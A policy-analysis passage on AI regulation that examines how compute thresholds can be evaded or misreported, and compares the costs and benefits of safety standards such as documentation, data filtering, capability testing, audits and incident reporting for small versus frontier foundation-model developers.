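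A provider could avoid a compute threshold by falsely reporting a figure below it, and even an honest report could be too low. With the 30 per cent margin that the EU allows for compute estimates, a provider that honestly reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to verify the compute that providers report.

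Cloud companies' billing records could serve the same purpose as French payroll records, since they show which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari considers this method ready to use. But the records don't cover developers that own their data centres, and no single cloud company can see all of a training run split among several.

### Whether covering every model would help

A standard for all foundation models would replace the frontier threshold with a much lower boundary. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's guide figure of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it. Few developers would make a useful general model much weaker to get below that figure, especially if the standard required only a few documents. But if every model needed an expensive audit, a small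 developer would have a stronger reason to avoid the law than a frontier company has now.

A law covering every foundation model would also give developers more reason to dispute whether their models count as foundation models. Under a frontier-only law, the developer of a modest model has no need to argue that it is specialised. Under the broader law, that argument could free the developer from all its duties.

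A wider scope could also lead more developers to leave a market. A company with billions of euros in European sales will probably stay and comply, but a foreign start-up with €100,000 in sales would not spend €200,000 on compliance. If the start-up's terms clearly exclude distribution in the EU, any business that builds the model into a European product becomes the model's provider. That business may know little about how the start-up trained the model, so it could struggle to write the required documents and might have to choose another model.

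The rules are hardest to enforce against foreign developers of open-weight models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model for download in the EU has placed it on the market, even if it has no European office. But providers of open-source models below the upper level don't have to appoint an EU representative. If such a provider also has no European revenue or property, the AI Office would have difficulty questioning it or collecting a fine. Even if the office persuaded websites to remove the model, existing copies would remain.

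If all models had to meet a common set of duties and those at the top had to meet stricter ones, developers would still have an incentive to stay below the upper threshold. Legislators could weaken that incentive by adding duties in smaller steps. For example, they could require a short capability test at 10^24 FLOP and outside audits only at a higher level. A developer would then save less by stopping just below any one step, though the law would become more complicated.

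### Data that would settle the question

The most direct test would compare the number of models just below a threshold before and after a law takes effect, but there may currently be too few models for a reliable answer. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, of which two were above 10^26. If the other 28 were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about three would have been within 20 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26. With an average of three, six or more would turn up by chance about one time in 12, so finding six would not be strong evidence that developers were staying below the threshold.

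Regulators could learn more by comparing developers' reported compute with chip and billing records. The appropriate response would depend on the combination of results.

| Clustering below the threshold in developers' reports | Clustering in independent records | Likely explanation | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Developers are under-reporting | Audit compute figures |
| Yes | Yes | Developers are changing their models to avoid the duties | Use smaller steps, or add a capability test |
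| No | No | The threshold has little effect on training plans | Keep the threshold, if it still identifies dangerous models |

Researchers should also record when each major model becomes available in the EU and elsewhere, and the reason for any delay. If delays grew after August 2026 for models just above 10^25 FLOP but not for those just below, the stricter duties would be a likely cause. If small models without systemic risk disappeared from Europe at the same rate as larger ones, the duties that apply to both groups or another European law would be a more likely explanation. Developers' planning documents would be the best evidence of intent, and the AI Office could ask for them when a company cuts short a training run that was about to cross the threshold.

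## What each standard would cost and achieve if applied to every foundation model

A standard for every foundation model would cover both Alpaca, which cost less than $600 to make, and models at the EU's upper threshold, which the European Commission estimates cost tens of millions of euros to train. A requirement that a large company could easily meet could end a small project, so the right scope may differ between standards.

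The table compares eight standards, most of them from the 2023 proposal. The costs are rough figures for a single model from a small developer.

| Standard | Cost to a small developer | What it would find in a small or mid-sized model | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | About €100 for a register entry, thousands of euros for a full report | Known weaknesses and unsuitable uses | Works, if people who modify the model add their own documents |
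| Training-data checks | Thousands of euros for a sample checked by hand | Abuse images, personal data, hazardous knowledge, some poisoned data | Works, and users can't easily undo it |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Perhaps €20,000 for a screen, €1 million for a full test | Usually nothing, occasionally an unexpected ability | Works only before release, with the safeguards off |
| Outside audit | $300,000 or more | False claims and careless procedures | Outsiders can study the model freely, but not the company's records |
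| Rules for release | Little to write, but a failed test could cost the developer its product | Nothing without good tests | Essential, because nobody can reverse the release |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Little for reports, more for watching use | Failures and misuse that the tests missed | Reporting works, but monitoring and recall mostly don't |
| Security of model weights | Modest for basic protection, very high against hostile states | Tampering, more than harmful theft | Secrecy ends, but users can still check for tampering |
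| Risk assessment before training | A few days of staff time | Risky choices of data or purpose | Works, because it comes before release |

### Where the cost figures come from

Most published estimates come from officials, campaigners or people who work on audits, and few concern small models. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated the cost of complying with the planned AI Act. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported the estimate as 17 per cent of total AI investment costs. Three of the study's researchers later explained that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had none of the necessary practices in place.

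People also disagreed about whether to count the cost of a quality management system, meaning a company's written procedures for checking its own work. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the Act, included this cost. Commission staff left it out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. A medical-device manufacturer may have them, but five people training a language model are much less likely to.

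The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest version under discussion, for a general-purpose model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. The Future Society wanted binding rules for general-purpose models and published its estimate shortly before the final negotiations over the Act.

| Duty | How The Future Society reached the figure | Estimated cost |
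|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Five extra staff for three months, on San Francisco salaries | €362,500 |
| External evaluation | Interviews with experts and prices in comparable industries | €101,162 |
| Documentation and quality management | Figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment | €360,000 |

The total of about €824,000 was 1.34 per cent of what the group thought a developer would invest in such a model. For a model at 10^26 FLOP, the total rose to about €1.4 million, but its share of the investment fell to 0.07 per cent.

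These percentages are for a rich developer. The group assumed an investment of €60.7 million at 10^24 FLOP. About two-thirds of that was a year's wages, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022, and most of the rest went on chips and other hardware. The same compliance work would add 27 per cent to the costs of a start-up that rented its chips and spent €3 million in total. The estimate is therefore fair evidence that the leading companies can afford strict duties, but not that all developers can.

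### Documentation

The cost of documentation depends mainly on whether the law also requires a quality management system. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which set out the case for simplifying the AI Act, estimated that documenting a high-risk system and providing information about it would cost about €8,000. Entering a system in the EU's database would take up to two and a half hours, or €100 at €40 an hour. The Commission was trying to show how much its changes would save, so it had little reason to understate these costs.

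Neither figure covers general-purpose models, but registering a model should take about as long as registering a high-risk system. A report on a model's data, tests and weaknesses would take longer, especially if the developer had kept poor records. Legal advice could cost more than writing the report. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study, found that companies struggled more with overlapping EU laws than with the AI Act itself, and that smaller firms often couldn't tell which rules applied to them. A short official template would help smaller firms more than a longer list of exemptions.

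Documentation can show other businesses what nobody has tested, but it won't uncover an ability that the developer never looked for. It also works for open-weight models, because the developer can publish the report beside the download. It works less well once other people modify the model. The EU normally asks modifiers to document only their own changes, so someone using a model that three companies have modified in turn may need four sets of documents to understand it.

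### Training-data checks

A developer can check a sample of its training data by hand and scan the rest with software. China's standard requires a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data. At two minutes an item and €40 an hour, that would cost about €5,300 per type. Copyright disputes could make a thorough review of sources far more expensive, but a developer can search for abuse images or personal data without settling who owns each item.

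Filtering training data can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the small non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford removed text related to biological threats from the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. Fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of related text mostly failed to restore the missing knowledge.

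Filtering training data is especially useful for open-weight models because users can't simply switch the protection off, as they can with a model's trained refusals. However, filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Hacking skills are also much harder to filter out because they overlap with ordinary programming. Even so, checking data is one of the few standards that a small developer can afford and that still works after release.

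### Dangerous-capability testing

Running a test on a small model costs very little. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that, at April 2025 prices, running a set of hacking exercises called Cybench would cost $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1, $2.26 on a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and $197.14 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The gap was still wide in August 2026, when *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, cost $44 to run on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3,272 on Claude Fable 5.

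Most of the expense of testing falls outside the reported cost of running the tests. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, leaves infrastructure, storage and analysts' time out of its reported costs. Writing the tests also costs money. DSIT, the British technology department, valued a contract to develop chemistry and biology tests for the country's AI safety institute at £950,000. A government can spread that cost across every model it tests, which would come to about £3,200 each for 300 models, but a small developer could not pay the full amount alone.

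Prices have fallen, but Thompson found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen because newer models reason for longer, and that independent and academic testers could no longer afford it. This is mainly a problem with leading models, since a small model that answers briefly and fails early is cheap to test.

For an open-weight model, testers should also try to bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning it, as an attacker would. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, by the usual formula. One H100 chip running at half its peak speed could do that in seven hours. Preparing suitable data and judging the results would take experts much longer.

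Such tests would find nothing alarming in most small models. The exceptions are likely to be models that learned from a much stronger model, were trained on specialised data such as DNA, or reason for a long time before answering. A developer can report all three features before anyone runs a test, so a regulator could use them to decide which small models to test first.

### Release rules and assessment before training

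A release rule, such as the deployment protocol in the 2023 proposal, may take an afternoon to write. Obeying it could ruin a company that has only one model, so the developer should write the rule before it sees the test results. Without a credible test, every model would pass and the rule would achieve nothing.

The case for release rules is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them later. So a small developer should at least have to state that it tested such a model before releasing it, and what result would have stopped the release.

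Assessing risk before training takes a lot of work at the frontier, where the developer has to forecast abilities that no model has yet shown. The developer of an ordinary model can look at existing models of similar size and training. If it plans to train a 7-billion-parameter model on web pages and books, it can learn roughly what to expect from dozens of comparable models. If it plans to add a large collection of virus genomes, it should first ask a biologist, which takes little effort and leaves time to change the data.

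### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit for frontier companies, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, a small team examines one system for a few weeks, using some confidential information but largely accepting the company's account. The team can find obvious dangerous abilities and clear gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not deliberate concealment or abilities that take great skill to bring out. At the second level, auditors spend months reproducing a sample of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use.

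They estimate that a first-level audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, which are not yet practical, could cost several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Many of them work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI companies, or promote the practice, and those organisations would benefit if audits were legally required. But that interest gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the price, and they recommend audits only for frontier companies.

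A small developer that could afford an audit would still get little for the money, because much of an audit concerns things it may not have, such as a portfolio of unreleased models or a large internal safety team. Independent researchers can study an open-weight model without asking permission, which replaces part of an audit at no cost to the developer, but they can't see the training data or find out which test results the developer left out. Spot checks of the developer's published claims would be a better use of a regulator's money than annual audits of every developer.

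### Monitoring, incidents and security

Usually, only whoever hosts a model can monitor how people use it. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't monitor much of that use, although cloud companies that run the model for others could watch for abuse on their own services.

Incident reporting is easier to extend. It requires little more than a public contact address, somebody to read the messages and a duty to pass on serious cases. In Illinois, a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A three-person company may struggle to meet a 24-hour deadline over a weekend, but it could meet a longer one for less urgent problems. User reports would also catch faults that no test anticipated, such as a model that gives the wrong drug dose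 in one language.

The value of security standards depends more on a model's size than the value of any other standard does. A frontier company has to protect parameters that a hostile government might want to steal. If someone steals a small model, the developer loses some business, but the public is no less safe if anyone can already download an equally good one. Tampering is a greater risk than theft for these models, because someone who replaces a popular model's files with an altered copy could plant a backdoor in every product that uses it. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring a second login step for anyone who can change the files and by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets users check that their copy is genuine. These precautions cost little and also work for open-weight models.

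### A cheap screen before a full test

Deciding which models a standard should cover is hardest for testing, because testing is both the most useful standard for catastrophic risks and one of the most expensive. A regulator could split testing into two stages. The figures below are illustrative.

If there are 300 foundation models and a full test costs €1 million, about the price of a second-level audit, testing them all would cost €300 million. The regulator could instead give every model a €20,000 screen and fully test only the worst-scoring tenth. The screens would cost €6 million and the 30 full tests €30 million, or €36 million in total. The €20,000 for each screen would pay for about two weeks of work by someone on a €200,000 salary and leave about €12,000 for computing.

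Screening saves €264 million but misses some dangerous models. Suppose ten of the 300 models are dangerous and full testing would identify all ten. If each one the screen misses has a 10 per cent chance of causing €1 billion in damage that a full test would have prevented, each miss has an expected cost of €100 million.

| Approach | Dangerous models missed | Cost of testing | Expected damage | Total |
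|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for all 300 | 0 | €300 million | €0 | €300 million |
| Screen that catches 90% | 1 | €36 million | €100 million | €136 million |
| Screen that catches 80% | 2 | €36 million | €200 million | €236 million |
| Screen that catches 70% | 3 | €36 million | €300 million | €336 million |
| Screen that catches 50% | 5 | €36 million | €500 million | €536 million |

On these assumptions, the screen is the better choice if it catches more than about 74 per cent of the dangerous models. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, testing every model would cost more than it saved, even if the screen missed all ten dangerous models. If a missed model could contribute to an epidemic, €1 billion would be far too low an estimate of the damage, and the screen would have to be nearly perfect.

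The regulator could also set a stricter pass mark. If the screen sent 60 models for full testing instead of 30, the bill would be €66 million, less than a quarter of the cost of fully testing every model. This is probably the best way to reduce the number of harmful models the screen misses, because failing a harmless model only adds the cost of a full test.

Random checks on the models that pass the screen would be less effective at finding dangerous ones. If two of the 270 models that passed were dangerous, full tests of 15 chosen at random would have only an 11 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The checks would be worth doing mainly to learn whether the screen is badly wrong. If three of the 15 were dangerous, the regulator would know to replace the screen.

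### Who would do the work

Staff may be harder to find than money. If every full test took five people three months, as The Future Society assumed for internal evaluation, testing 300 models would take 375 person-years, compared with about 38 for 30 models.

The EU has had to buy in much of the expertise for such tests. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender, divided into six lots, for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that a consortium led by FAR.AI had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One member, SecureBio (2026), was already developing biological tests for the US government. Sharing specialists is efficient for the two governments, but it also suggests that few are available.

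Wider coverage could make auditors more independent of the largest developers. Financial auditors often face limits on how much of their income may come from one client, typically 10 or 15 per cent. An auditor with a 10 per cent limit needs at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier companies willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues note that work for other AI companies would make such a limit easier to meet. A modest market for checking smaller models could therefore help, as long as it didn't take auditors' best people away from the most dangerous systems.

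Governments would also need staff to enforce the standards. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 50 more people to enforce the rules for at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more systems within large online platforms. At the same ratio, 300 foundation models would take about 45 people, or €2.7 million a year at the Commission's average cost of €60,000 each. That might pay for checking documents and following up warning signs, but not for full tests. An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that SB 53, which covers only a few companies, would cost the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year.

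The Illinois law lets the state divide the cost of administering it among large frontier developers. A government could fund a register of all foundation models the same way, so that small developers would submit information without paying for the register. The large companies would object to paying for the supervision of their competitors, though they would benefit if the register prevented a scandal that would damage the whole industry.

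### Guidance that already exists

Several organisations have written guidance for foundation models, and some of it is meant only for the largest, even though it appears to cover them all.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, publishes a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models. The center asks developers to identify likely misuse, test their models with outside attackers and decide in advance which risks are unacceptable. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should offer access it can still control and wait to see whether serious problems emerge. The profile nominally covers all foundation models, but it is intended mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art ones, and others can borrow from it.

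The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models in January 2025. The draft's seven objectives include anticipating misuse, preventing model theft, measuring the risk of misuse, managing that risk before release and responding to misuse afterwards. The 2023 executive order applied the term "dual-use foundation model" to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious security risks. The guidance therefore doesn't cover most small models, though a cautious developer could still use it as a checklist.

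ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, whatever its size. The organisation must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and keep improving. An outside body can certify compliance. The certificate covers the company's management and doesn't limit what its models can do, so a certified company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, a draft European standard for quality management under the AI Act, has a similar structure, with chapters on responsibilities, planning and documented information. Small companies may find this paperwork harder than the technical work.

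The security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, comes closest to a workable set of duties for all developers. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers must keep track of their models and data, control access to them, test their security and publish cryptographic hashes for components they share. The standard excludes models built only for academic research and never deployed. It deals more with attacks on AI systems than with harm done by using them, so it would have to be combined with rules on testing and documentation.

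Some evidence suggests that small developers will follow standards voluntarily. The first companies to sign the EU's code of practice, in August 2025, included Pleias, a small French developer of language models, and Bria AI, which makes image generators. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a ranking by researchers at Stanford and other universities, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100. Writer and AI21 Labs, two much smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses, came next, ahead of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But Midjourney, another small company, tied for last place with xAI on 14 points.

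Company size doesn't determine how much a developer discloses. The companies at the top of the index sell to businesses, which ask more questions than people who want a chatbot or a picture. But the index covers only 13 companies and measures disclosure, not safety. It also leaves out the many small developers who publish a model with hardly any description.

### How frontier standards reach smaller developers

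A frontier-only law can affect developers it doesn't cover, because customers, insurers and courts may come to expect those developers to follow practices that the largest companies have made normal.

Contracts are the most direct route. A bank that receives safety documents from one supplier will probably ask its other suppliers for the same. Governments can do this on a larger scale. In December 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies that buy language models to obtain basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model or its data. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require audits before governments buy frontier AI for uses such as health and defence.

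Insurers can add to the pressure by charging less to insure products that use audited models, or by refusing to insure products that don't. This helps a small business that builds on a frontier model, because it can rely on one audit of that model instead of investigating it alone. But a small developer with a competing model may lose the sale if it can't afford an audit, even if its model is safer.

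Courts work more slowly. In a negligence case, an American court usually asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable but isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but radios were cheap and the court thought a careful owner would have had one.

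The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a €20,000 screen would prevent a loss of €1 billion, it is worth its cost if the chance of that loss exceeds one in 50,000. A €1 million test that would prevent the same loss is worth its cost only if the chance exceeds one in 1,000. A court might therefore expect a small developer to run the screen but not the full test. Judges rarely have such exact figures, and a victim would still have to prove that the lack of the precaution caused the harm.

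Some states link voluntary standards to liability more explicitly. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that finds a violation through its own review if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. This gives a small developer a clear reason to adopt a standard and some certainty about which one will count.

When small developers are unsure what is required of them, informal standards can burden them more than a law would. Each customer may send a different questionnaire, and a lawyer may advise copying a frontier company's safety framework as a precaution. A short legal duty that applied to everyone could be cheaper, because the developer could write one report and give it to every customer.

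Informal pressure also fails where it would be most useful, with developers who upload free models anonymously. They have no customers to satisfy, buy no insurance and may be impossible to sue. The websites that host such models could reach many of these developers by asking for a description and a screening result before listing the most capable models.
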